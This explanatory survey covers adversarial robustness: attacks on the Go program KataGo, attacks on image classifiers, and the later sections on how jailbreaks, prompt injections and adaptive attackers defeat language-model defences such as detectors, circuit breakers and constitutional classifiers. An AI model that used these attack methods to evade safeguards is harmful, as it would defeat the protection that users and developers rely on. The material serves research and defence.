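The final defender never trained against the attacker from the ninth round, which won 59% of games against it at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. To imitate an outsider who had never seen the intermediate defenders, the researchers also trained a new attacker from the early copy that didn't yet use rings. Its training took less than 5% as much computing as the defender's. It found another cyclic attack and won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

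The ninth-round attacker won more than half its games at 4,096 visits, so the drop to 4% doesn't show that enough search makes the defender safe from outsiders. Effective attacks exist at that level, but the outsider didn't find one. It might have with more training. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days and then abruptly found a strategy that worked against deep search. Tseng and colleagues say they can't predict whether the outsider would have had a similar breakthrough.

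The ninth-round attacker also won 36% of games at 4,096 visits against the December 2023 version of KataGo, which it had never trained against. Hand-made positions and nine rounds of training therefore seem to have left some of the same weaknesses.

The nine rounds made KataGo somewhat weaker at ordinary play. The final defender lost 66% of its games to the version it started from when both used 4,096 visits, though it was still far better than any human.

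### A different kind of network

KataGo's network was convolutional, so most of its layers combined information only from neighbouring points. Information about one side of a large ring had to pass through many layers to reach the other side. Wu proposed that this might be why the network learned a faulty way of judging rings.

To check, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program learned entirely by playing itself. With enough search it played at the level of a top human, and it won two of three games against professionals.

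A retrained cyclic attacker beat the transformer program in 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Even the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. The researchers constructed a ring position on an 11×11 board that Black was winning, but the transformer program gave White an 80% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, it correctly gave White about a 2% chance.

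This is good evidence that convolution isn't the main cause, although a much deeper transformer might behave differently. A hybrid of the two designs, which other researchers tested at about the same time, was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable. The programs do share a training method, self-play. A program that plays only against itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so if it never attacks rings, it never needs to learn to defend them.

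Wang and colleagues point out that idealised self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, which no opponent can exploit. The Go results show that real self-play can fall far short of that ideal, even when it produces a superhuman player.

### The cost of finding an attack

Tseng and colleagues propose measuring a defender's robustness as the least computing needed to train an attacker that reaches a target win rate, such as 50%, against it. The attacker may use no more computing per move than the defender.

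Nobody can try every way of training an attacker, so a successful attack only gives an upper limit on this number. At the 50% level, the compute used to train the defender is always an upper limit, because an exact copy of the defender would win half the games. An attack reveals a serious weakness if it takes much less compute than that.

The table gives the compute used to train the main attacks, including any earlier attacker that a new one started from. In the final column, the nine-round defender's compute also includes the training of the attackers it faced.

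| Defence | Attacker | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's GPU-days | Share of defender's training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 2,223 | 10% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 1,865 | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 4,476 | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Large ring | 4,096 | 75% | 3,671 | 9% |
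| Nine rounds | Outsider | 512 | 81% | 1,401 | 5% |
| Nine rounds | Ninth-round attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 7,337 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 2,632 | 467% |

The defences did increase the compute needed for a successful attack. At 4,096 visits, the least compute-intensive attack in the table that wins at least half its games took 2,223 GPU-days before any defence, 3,671 against the May 2024 version and 7,337 after the nine rounds, about 3.3 times the original figure. There may be attacks needing less compute that nobody has found, so the true increase could be smaller.

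An attacker who can start from somebody else's work needs much less compute. Most of the large-ring attacker's total of 3,671 GPU-days went into its predecessors, and the retraining took only 293. The 467% figure for the vision transformer is high partly because that program had only 563 GPU-days of training, compared with more than 20,000 for KataGo, so almost any attacker's compute would look large next to it. Adapting the existing cyclic attacker to the vision transformer took 409 GPU-days.

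Defending against a known attack took far less compute than finding a new one. Over the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. In the fourth round, the defence took 8 GPU-days and the attack took 1,195.

These numbers are favourable to reactive defence. A defender who sees each new attack can fix it with a small fraction of the effort the attacker needed, and could keep doing so indefinitely if losing a few games in between doesn't matter. Tseng and colleagues don't test this fully, because their threat model keeps the defender fixed while the attacker trains. They suggest letting the defender update during that training. That could work for a program available only through its owner's servers. But KataGo is free to download, so an attacker can practise on a private copy, and the defender would have nothing to react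 to until the attack was finished.

The compute needed to train an attack is only one measure of robustness. Tseng and colleagues call a system "human-robust" if an ordinarily skilled person could not take over from it at any point and reliably get a much better result. None of the defended programs meets this standard, since an amateur could step in at the critical moment and capture the group inside the ring.

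### Why the protection didn't spread

The rings in all these attacks look nearly the same to a human. The attackers from the nine rounds varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it, but a person who knows how to beat one attacker could almost certainly beat the rest. The defended networks apparently learned to handle particular shapes but not rings in general.

Wu gives a reason for this in the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. Whether a ring survives depends on how many liberties each group has, which liberties they share, how large their eyes are, whether there are fights over repeated captures, and how many groups are involved. These factors combine into an enormous number of cases. People tend to understand the idea after a few examples, but a network seems to need examples across most of the combinations. Training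 on more rings makes the network right in most cases but leaves exceptions that an attacker can find.

If this is correct, one remedy is to train on many more attacks, which would require a way to produce them with less compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents one possibility, MADRID, which searches for varied situations in which a game-playing program makes mistakes. It doesn't have to train attackers, which used by far the most compute in the nine rounds. But a list of bad positions may be less useful than an attacker that can steer a real game into them.

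Another remedy is to vary the attacks. In the nine rounds, KataGo faced one new attacker at a time, each descended from the one before, and all of them used rings. In population-based training, the defender practises against many separately trained opponents. Eugene Vinitsky and colleagues tried a version of this on simulated robots in 2020. Robots trained against a population of adversaries were more robust than those trained against a single adversary, which new adversaries could easily exploit.

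Czempin and Gleave applied the idea to two-player games. They suspected that earlier defences had failed because the victims met too narrow a range of adversaries. In two simple simulated environments, population training meant new attackers had to train for longer to beat the victim, and larger populations gave more protection. The gain was similar in Go, where attacks required more compute but remained possible.

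It's unclear how well this would work for a program like KataGo. Wang and colleagues think population methods may be more robust than self-play but need more computing power, and training a single Go attacker already takes hundreds or thousands of GPU-days. Starting attackers from different points also doesn't guarantee variety. Training from the same early copy produced the gift attack against one defender and another ring attack against the nine-round defender. A population of Go attackers might therefore contain many kinds of ring attack and little else, although that could still be enough to teach the network the general idea behind them.

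KataGo's developers have kept adding examples. Wu told Go Magic that the program now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong, but that the underlying problem is "still unsolved" because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on all of them. KataGo also has new transformer networks. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from AI Sensei, a Go analysis service that uses them, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings of complicated fights. Nobody appears to have published a test of these networks against newly trained cyclic attackers. Tseng and colleagues' transformer was a much weaker player, but its vulnerability to rings appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the program improved.

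## Does training an image classifier against one attack protect it from others?

An attacker in Go can only play legal moves, but nobody has a complete list of the ways to alter a photograph without changing what a person sees in it. Developers therefore train image classifiers on only some of these alterations, usually small changes to pixel values. This gives some protection against other kinds of attack, but the amount varies widely, and beyond a certain point more training on one attack can make the classifier worse against the rest.

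### How adversarial training works

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, express adversarial training as one formula:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and L is the loss, a penalty for wrong answers. The attacker looks for the change δ that raises the loss most, and the developer looks for weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

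In practice the developer alternates between the two problems, and needs fresh attacks for each batch of training pictures because the weights keep changing.

The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which has five steps:

1. Start from a random point in the allowed region around the picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise it.
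3. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If the picture has left the allowed region, move it back to the nearest point inside.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

When the limit applies to each pixel separately, one round is:

x_new = Π( x_old + α · sign(∇L) )

Here α is the step size, ∇L is the gradient, and Π is the move back into the allowed region.

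Mądry and colleagues found good evidence that PGD searches this region well. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several pictures, and the final losses for each picture were close together, with no outliers. They conjecture that no other attack that uses only gradients would do much better. Their best classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories, was 46% accurate against their strongest attacks.

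A low worst-case loss covers new methods of attack as long as they stay within S, but gives no guarantee about changes outside it.

### What counts as a small change

Developers usually define S by a distance. An L∞ limit caps the change to any single pixel, while an L2 limit caps the straight-line distance from the original image (the square root of the sum of the squared changes).

Suppose a picture has only two pixels, with brightness 100 and 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. Under an L∞ limit of 8, the attacker can set the first anywhere from 92 to 108 and the second anywhere from 192 to 208. Say PGD starts at (103, 198) with a step size of 3, and the loss rises when the first pixel gets brighter and the second gets darker. PGD moves to (106, 195) and then to (109, 192). The first pixel is now out of range, so PGD lowers it to 108.

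The result, (108, 192), is about 11.3 from the original in a straight line, so an L2 limit of 10 would exclude it. That limit would, however, allow (110, 200), which the L∞ limit excludes. A classifier that withstands every attack within one limit can still fail against an attack that only the other allows.

The mismatch is larger in real pictures. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, three colours for each of 32 × 32 pixels. With values scaled from 0 to 1, common limits are 8/255 (about 0.03) for L∞ and 0.5 for L2. Changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 limit. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the L2 limit but is about 16 times the L∞ limit.

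Both limits also exclude changes that people would barely notice. In a picture that is black on the left and white on the right, moving the boundary by one pixel changes 96 values from one extreme to the other. The L2 distance is about 9.8, nearly 20 times the L2 limit.

Carlini and colleagues accept that distance limits of this kind poorly match real threats. They still defend the limits as a useful exercise, because they are precise and because a classifier that fails against small pixel changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

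### Most other defences failed within their own limits

Adversarial training became the standard defence partly because so many alternatives failed. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten ways of detecting attacked pictures and got past all of them. One, which Grosse and colleagues had proposed, gave the classifier an extra category for attacked pictures and trained it to put them there. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that Carlini and Wagner had built for the undefended classifier. When they aimed the same attack method at the defended classifier, it succeeded every time, with changes to the pictures only about 10% larger on average.

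In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some of these seven cleaned up each picture before classifying it, using a step that has no useful gradient. Because a cleaned picture looks much like the original, the researchers ran the cleaning step as normal but computed the gradient as if the step had changed nothing. Against defences that used randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. These methods completely defeated six of the seven defences and partly defeated the other.

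Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on masking. It kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, close to the figure its developers had reported.

By 2020, nearly all researchers who proposed a defence were testing it with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, still broke all 13 published defences they chose, using only well-known techniques. The designers had often reused an attack that someone else had adapted to a different defence. Many had also combined their idea with adversarial training, and several of these combinations were less robust than adversarial training alone. If the attack used in training is too weak to find images that fool the classifier, the classifier doesn't learn to resist stronger attacks.

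Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people can't automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needs its own. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could build these attacks. Its agent broke 75% of defences written as homework-style exercises but only 13% of those from real research code, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. AI agents have improved a great deal since those results came out in March 2025, so attacks of this kind probably take much less effort now.

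Both Athalye and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues attacked each defence within the threat model its designers had stated, so the defences they broke had failed against attacks they were supposed to stop. Adversarial training has held up much better within its stated threat model, but Athalye and colleagues note that training only on L∞ attacks gives limited robustness under other distance measures.

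### Testing against attacks left out of training

Kang and colleagues measured how limited it is. They trained 48 classifiers on photographs from 100 categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection, using eight kinds of attack. Two were L∞ and L2. The others were:

- L1, which limits the sum of all the changes
- Elastic, which warps the picture
- JPEG, which alters the compressed form of the picture
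- Fog and Snow, which imitate weather
- Gabor, which covers the picture with a wavy texture

Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each classifier with specialists. For an attack A at six sizes, the score is:

UAR(A) = 100 × (sum of the classifier's accuracies) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on A)

A score of 100 means the classifier does as well as the best classifiers trained on A. The mean unforeseen attack robustness (mUAR) averages this score over the six attacks other than L∞ and L2, so all six are unforeseen for a classifier trained only on L∞ or L2. The test suite is called ImageNet-UA.

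The table shows some of the results. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered pictures.

| Training | Clean accuracy | L∞ score | L2 score | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L∞, size 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L∞, size 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| L∞, size 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L∞, size 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, size 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
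| L∞ size 16 and L2 size 4,800 together | 68.4% | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

Raising the L∞ training size from 8 to 32 increased the score on L∞ attacks from 82.6 to 88.1 but lowered the mUAR from 42.2 to 31.8. A developer who tested only against L∞ attacks, as most researchers did at the time, would have thought the larger size was an improvement.

L2 training carried over better, raising the mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7. (An L2 change of size 2,400, spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 values in one of these pictures, changes each by only about 6 out of 255.) It helped substantially against every attack except Fog, including warping and snow, which look nothing like small pixel changes. Training on one attack can therefore protect a classifier from others that its developer never considered. But there is still a large gap between this classifier and those trained specifically against each attack,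 which scored above 80 on their own attacks and often above 90.

Training against more than one attack didn't close the gap. Training against L∞ and L2 together took twice as much compute as training against L2 alone, and raised the best mUAR by only 0.2. Training against L∞ and Elastic together worked poorly even against Elastic, and never matched training against moderate Elastic warping alone.

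Some classifiers gained robustness without training on any attacks. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of ordinary edits to each picture, raised one network's mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2. That is well below the score from L2 training, but the network's clean accuracy also rose slightly.

In a 2023 revision led by Maximilian Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks and based a new benchmark on eight of them. A network's score is its average accuracy under those eight attacks. The same kind of network as before scored 1.6% with ordinary training, 10.0% with L∞ training and 13.9% with L2 training. DINOv2, a large modern network that learned from a huge collection of pictures without adversarial training, had the highest score, 27.7%. A smaller modern network with L∞ training scored 25.8%.

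General progress in computer vision has therefore brought some robustness to unforeseen attacks, but a network can still fail completely against particular attacks despite its average. Another modern network, ConvNeXt-V2, averaged 19.2% accuracy without adversarial training but got 0% against both JPEG and L∞ attacks. DINOv2 did not fail completely against any of the eight attacks, but its accuracy under Snow was 14.2%, about half its average.

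### The cost in clean accuracy

The best L2 training in 2019 cut clean accuracy from 86.7% to 76.8%, and adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on L∞ attacks of different sizes and tested each one at every size. The table gives the accuracy of some of these classifiers and of a conditional network that Hou and Liu designed.

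| Training size | No attack | Attack of 1/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1% | 57.9% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 1/255 | 93.1% | 86.8% | 51.0% | 20.5% |
| 4/255 | 88.5% | 83.9% | 65.5% | 36.6% |
| 8/255 | 84.1% | 80.3% | 65.7% | 43.1% |
| Conditional network | 93.9% | 87.5% | 66.4% | 45.2% |

Even within a single kind of attack, a classifier generally does best against attacks of about the size it trained on. Training at 8/255 also raised the error rate on ordinary pictures from 4.9% to 15.9%. In a harder test with 100 categories, the same training cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 75% to 56%. Hou and Liu attribute this to strong adversarial training making a network's internal features less sensitive to small differences, including the fine details that distinguish similar categories.

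Whether the training is worth the lost accuracy on ordinary pictures depends on how common attacks are. Suppose some of the pictures a classifier receives are attacks of size 8/255, and all errors do equal harm. The undefended classifier gets 95.1% of the ordinary pictures right and none of the attacked ones. Training at 8/255 loses 11 percentage points on the ordinary pictures and gains 43.1 on the attacked ones, so it improves overall accuracy only if attacks make up more than about 20% of the pictures, and few systems face that many. If an error on an attacked picture does 100 times as much harm as one on an ordinary picture, the threshold falls to about 0.25%.

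Hou and Liu's conditional network takes the expected attack size as an extra input and uses it to rescale and shift its internal features. This lets one network replace a set of specialists, each trained for one attack size, with only 4.6% more parameters. On CIFAR-10 it matched or beat nearly all of the specialists. It did less well on Tiny-ImageNet, a harder dataset, where the larger version kept 21.8% accuracy against attacks of size 8/255, compared with 39.6% for the specialist.

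Someone also has to give the network an expected perturbation size, but the attacker chooses the actual size. Hou and Liu report that the network still works reasonably well when the two differ. But the table includes only L∞ attacks, so these results don't show whether the network would resist warping or snow.

Some methods reduce the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on ordinary pictures. In the 2023 tests, Kang and colleagues combined L∞ training on CIFAR-10 with PixMix, which blends complex patterns into the training pictures. Average accuracy under unforeseen attacks rose from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy on ordinary pictures rose from 89.3% to 91.4%. A classifier that used PixMix without adversarial training was still more accurate on ordinary pictures, at 95.1%.

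### Trying to cover everything people can't see

*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) scored defences by their worst result as well as their average. It tested 16 CIFAR-10 classifiers against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, or 180 attacks in all. For each attack, the score was the classifier's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a network trained on that attack.

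The best average score was 67.8, but the best worst-case score was 3.3. If a specialist gets 50% accuracy against an attack, a classifier with a score of 3.3 gets less than 2%, which is below the 10% expected from random guessing among ten categories.

The worst-case score, the minimum over 180 attacks, is the one that matters against an attacker who can choose among them. It is a severe test, and the top classifier had trained on only about 12% of the attacks. Warping attacks were generally the hardest to resist. Extra training data raised the average score but left the worst-case score about the same. Longer training raised the average but lowered the worst-case score, so a developer who tracked only the average would have kept training.

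The two highest worst-case scores went to classifiers that used perceptual adversarial training, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues introduced in 2020. It aims to make S include every change that people wouldn't notice. Nobody has a formula for what people notice, so the method treats two pictures as similar if they produce similar activity inside an existing image-recognition network. A slight warp can change pixel values a lot and still count as small on this measure.

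In Kang and colleagues' 2023 tests on 100 ImageNet categories, the best classifier trained with ordinary distance limits scored 22.6%, and one that used perceptual training scored 26.2%. The top classifier scored 29.5% by combining perceptual training with variation regularisation. This method, from Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, adds a training penalty for how much a classifier's internal features vary under attack.

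These gains came against attacks the developers had not trained on, which supports the idea that a better description of the attack space gives broader protection. But the gains nearly disappear in the worst case, where variation regularisation raised the MultiRobustBench score only from 3.0 to 3.3. One possible reason is that the substitute network's measure of difference doesn't quite match human perception, so an attacker can look for changes that seem small to a person but that the network measures as large. Both classifiers also had a clean accuracy of about 72%, compared with 89% and 92% for the two with the best averages.

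### Guarantees inside a stated limit

A certified defence comes with a mathematical proof that no attack in a stated set can change the classifier's output for a given picture. The result therefore doesn't depend on how strong the tester's attacks were.

One method, bound propagation, starts with the range of values each pixel could take under attack and calculates the range of values each later part of the network could take. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is above the highest possible score for every other label, no attack within those pixel ranges can succeed.

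Another method, randomised smoothing, makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, and gives the label that the network chooses most often. A small change to the picture only slightly changes the mix of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the network gives the winning label to at least a share p of noisy copies, the answer can't change within an L2 distance of:

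R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is about 0.58. More noise can extend the guarantee but also makes the pictures harder to recognise. The developer has to estimate p from a sample of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

The guarantee holds only up to that distance. Moving the boundary in the black-and-white picture by one pixel changes it by an L2 distance of 9.8, about 17 times the certified distance. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes how Ghiasi and colleagues got past certified defences with the Shadow Attack, which makes smooth, shadow-like changes that are much larger than the certified distance but still look natural. The proofs were still correct, since they did not cover changes that large.

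Researchers have since certified classifiers against other attack spaces. Dai and colleagues list methods for small patches that the attacker can change completely, geometric changes such as rotation, and combinations of several distance limits. Each method requires a mathematical description of the space in advance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, calls a distance limit "a threat model, not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". It also notes that adversarial training can protect a classifier from altered pictures without revealing tampering with its training data.

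Recent tests cover more than one kind of attack. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) uses 12 attacks across L1, L2 and L∞, plus common image corruptions. But its tests are all synthetic, and it cites earlier evidence that robustness to synthetic corruptions is only weakly related to performance under natural variation in images. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that no current defence satisfactorily combines provable guarantees, practical robustness and scalability against the attacks that matter for deployed systems that handle both images and text.

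### Adding new attacks later

Developers who can't cover every attack in advance can retrain the classifier when a new one appears. The simplest way is fine-tuning, which continues the training with the new attack. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, found that this makes the classifier less robust to the attacks it had already learned to resist, so an attacker could go back to an old method.

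The gap between a classifier's robustness to two attacks is provably limited by how far each attack moves the classifier's logits, the raw scores it gives to the possible labels. This suggests penalising large movements in both the original training and each update. Across three image datasets and more than 100 combinations of attacks, the penalty improved robustness and added little to the training time.

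This approach fits Dai and colleagues' 2024 proposal to aim for fast recovery as well as robustness. The developer must still work out how to generate the new attack before training on it, and until then the classifier has only whatever protection carries over from training on earlier attacks.

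## Do language-model defences hold against attacks they were not built on?

Developers have mostly built and tested language-model defences on lists of prompts that worked in the past, and most of these defences fail once attackers adapt to them. Developers rely on such lists because nobody has a formula for every way of wording a request, whereas the developer of an image classifier can define a set of pixel changes to train against. Some newer defences start from something else, such as a description of the forbidden content or a limit on what an attack can cause. They have generally done better, but many still rely on known attacks at some stage, and each leaves some kinds of harm uncovered.

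Language models face two main kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer has forbidden, such as explaining how to make a nerve agent. In a prompt injection, somebody else targets the user by hiding instructions in material the model reads for them, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows those instructions. For example, an assistant summarising someone's inbox might find a message telling it to forward their bank statements to a stranger.

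Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research, give a formal definition. The attacker starts with a harmful request P that the model M would refuse, and rewrites it as P′. The jailbreak succeeds if:

Judge(M(P′), P) = true

The judge, often another language model, compares the reply with the original request, because the rewritten version may hide what the attacker wants. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful. Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured attacks by success rate alone. On that measure, a defence that gives a safe but useless reply to every prompt can look robust.

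### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

The 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked take four approaches. Three add to the model's instructions, for example by repeating the user's request after any untrusted text. Three train the model on examples of attacks. Four place a separate detector before or after the model, and two look for signs of an attack by using information that the attacker isn't supposed to have.

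Nasr and colleagues also used four kinds of attacker. The first followed gradients, as projected gradient descent does with images. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, and it was rewarded when they worked. The third ran an evolutionary search, which keeps the most successful prompts and varies them. The fourth was more than 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers chose the automated attack they thought most likely to succeed.

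| Approach | Defence | Success of the automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| Added instructions | RPO | 98% |
| Training on attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| Detector | PIGuard | 71% |
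| Hidden information | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the defence |
| Hidden information | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |

MetaSecAlign shows how large the gap between static and adaptive tests can be. Its developers reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does simulated office and banking tasks while reading material that contains injections from a fixed list. When Nasr and colleagues used an evolutionary search to write the injections for the same kind of task, the success rate rose to 96%.

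PIGuard and MELON did somewhat better than the other defences. But detectors such as PIGuard already raise more false alarms than the others, and a stricter setting would raise even more. MELON did better partly because the attacker didn't know how it worked. Once the attacker knew, the attack success rate rose to 95%, which is the fairer figure under Kerckhoffs's principle that a defence should hold even when the attacker knows its design.

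People were better attackers than the programs. On a selected set of tasks and defences, the evolutionary search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time. A language-model defence that survives every automated attack may therefore still fail against human attackers. With image classifiers, by contrast, a simple algorithm could beat any human attacker.

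A company can't use these results to estimate how often its own defence will fail. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on computing power, and some of their attacks had access to a detector's confidence score. They tested whether anyone could break each defence and did not try to measure how hard that was. They accept that detectors have some practical value because detectors stop unsophisticated attackers, who probably make up most of those a typical company faces.

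Nasr and colleagues compare the trained defences' failure to earlier results with images, where training helped only if it included a search for new attacks at every step.

### Training against changes to internal states

Searching for fresh attacks during training is harder with text than with images, because a program can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a word slightly different. Latent adversarial training avoids this problem by altering the numbers inside the network instead of the words. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, treat the network as two parts. The first part, f, turns an input x into an internal state, and the second, g, turns that state into an answer. Training then solves:

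min over θ of Σ [ max over δ of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

This method differs from ordinary adversarial training only in that it adds the harmful change δ, of size at most ε, to f(x) instead of x.

The hope is that many different inputs lead to similar internal states. If a hundred disguised versions of one harmful request all produce roughly the same state, training the model to behave well around that state could protect it from all of them, including any that nobody has written yet. Real attackers can't change the model's internal states directly, and Casper and colleagues don't assume they can. The training covers some states that no real input could produce.

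Latent training worked well on images. Casper and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier on 18 kinds of attack from the collection by Maximilian Kaufmann, Daniel Kang and colleagues, without using any of them in training. They plotted accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy on attacked ones, and latent training improved the area under the curve of best trade-offs by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. Most of their runs of ordinary adversarial training left the classifier less robust to these attacks than before.

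The gains on text were much smaller. For a classifier that detects descriptions of people being injured, the advantage over ordinary adversarial training was only 1.1% on misleading human-written passages.

Casper and colleagues also tried to remove trojans, which are hidden triggers planted in a model through its training data. They trained a chat model with 7 billion parameters without showing it the triggers. Latent training removed the trojans better than ordinary adversarial training on one dataset and worse on another, and some settings of both methods made a trojan more entrenched. The results also depended on which layer they altered, and they found no principled way to choose the size of the change.

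*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested a targeted version of latent adversarial training against jailbreaks, which Casper and colleagues had not done. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) explains that this version looks for internal changes that bring out a particular harmful behaviour, rather than any change that causes an error. Combined with other safety training, the targeted version gave the best average protection across five jailbreaking methods.

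*Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, later tested latent training against four standard jailbreaking methods and an adaptive attack. Against the original form of latent training, no standard method succeeded more than 30% of the time, and three succeeded 2% of the time or less, but the adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time. Against the targeted version, the best standard method succeeded 13% of the time and the adaptive attack 30%. Circuit Breakers, which also trains on a model's internal states, failed every time in Nasr and colleagues' test.

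Latent training can be called attack-agnostic because it needs no examples of attacks. It seems to give real protection against some attacks it wasn't built on, but much less against attackers who keep trying.

### Describing the forbidden content

A jailbreak is only useful if the model's reply contains what the attacker wanted, so a defender who can recognise that content doesn't need to recognise the trick that produced it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a defence they built on this idea at Anthropic. It uses two extra language models, one to check each prompt and one to check the reply as the protected model writes it.

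The training has five steps:

1. The researchers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example that recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not.
2. A language model without safety training writes a large number of requests and replies of each kind.
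3. Other programs vary these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. A language model that has read descriptions of known jailbreaks writes new attacks.
5. The researchers train the two classifiers on all of this material, along with a large set of harmless prompts to limit false alarms.

The reply classifier has to classify a reply before the reply is complete, so it is trained to predict after every token (a word or part of a word) whether the full reply will be harmful. It is penalised for each wrong prediction. In use, it cuts off the reply as soon as its score passes a threshold.

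Because of steps 3 and 4, the classifiers are only partly attack-agnostic. The definition of harm doesn't depend on how the attacker asks, but the classifiers learned to recognise harm partly from known jailbreaks. They also protect only against the harms in the constitution, which in these tests mainly involved chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues can add a new harm by editing the constitution and generating new examples, but only after someone has identified it.

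They aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every question in a dangerous field. They argue that an amateur weapon-maker needs correct answers to many questions in a row and can't tell when one is wrong. The programmer Simon Willison objected that a jailbreak that works on only some questions would still be worrying. That seems right for an attacker who already knows most of the process and needs help with one step.

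Sharma and colleagues offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying. They extracted some harmful information, but none of them got all ten answers with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

The prototype also refused too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical version. It cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, used 23.7% more computing power than an unprotected model and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests. The 3,000 hours of human testing were done on the prototype, so the paper doesn't show that the practical version can withstand determined people.

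In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic points out that the demo was easier to beat than a real product. Participants could have their answers graded automatically, while a real criminal would have to try out the recipe, and the company didn't update the classifiers during the week. In practice, it could add a reactive defence on top of the proactive classifiers by watching for users who repeatedly set them off and retraining on the attacks those users find. A method called Rapid Response automates this approach.

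### The next version of the classifiers

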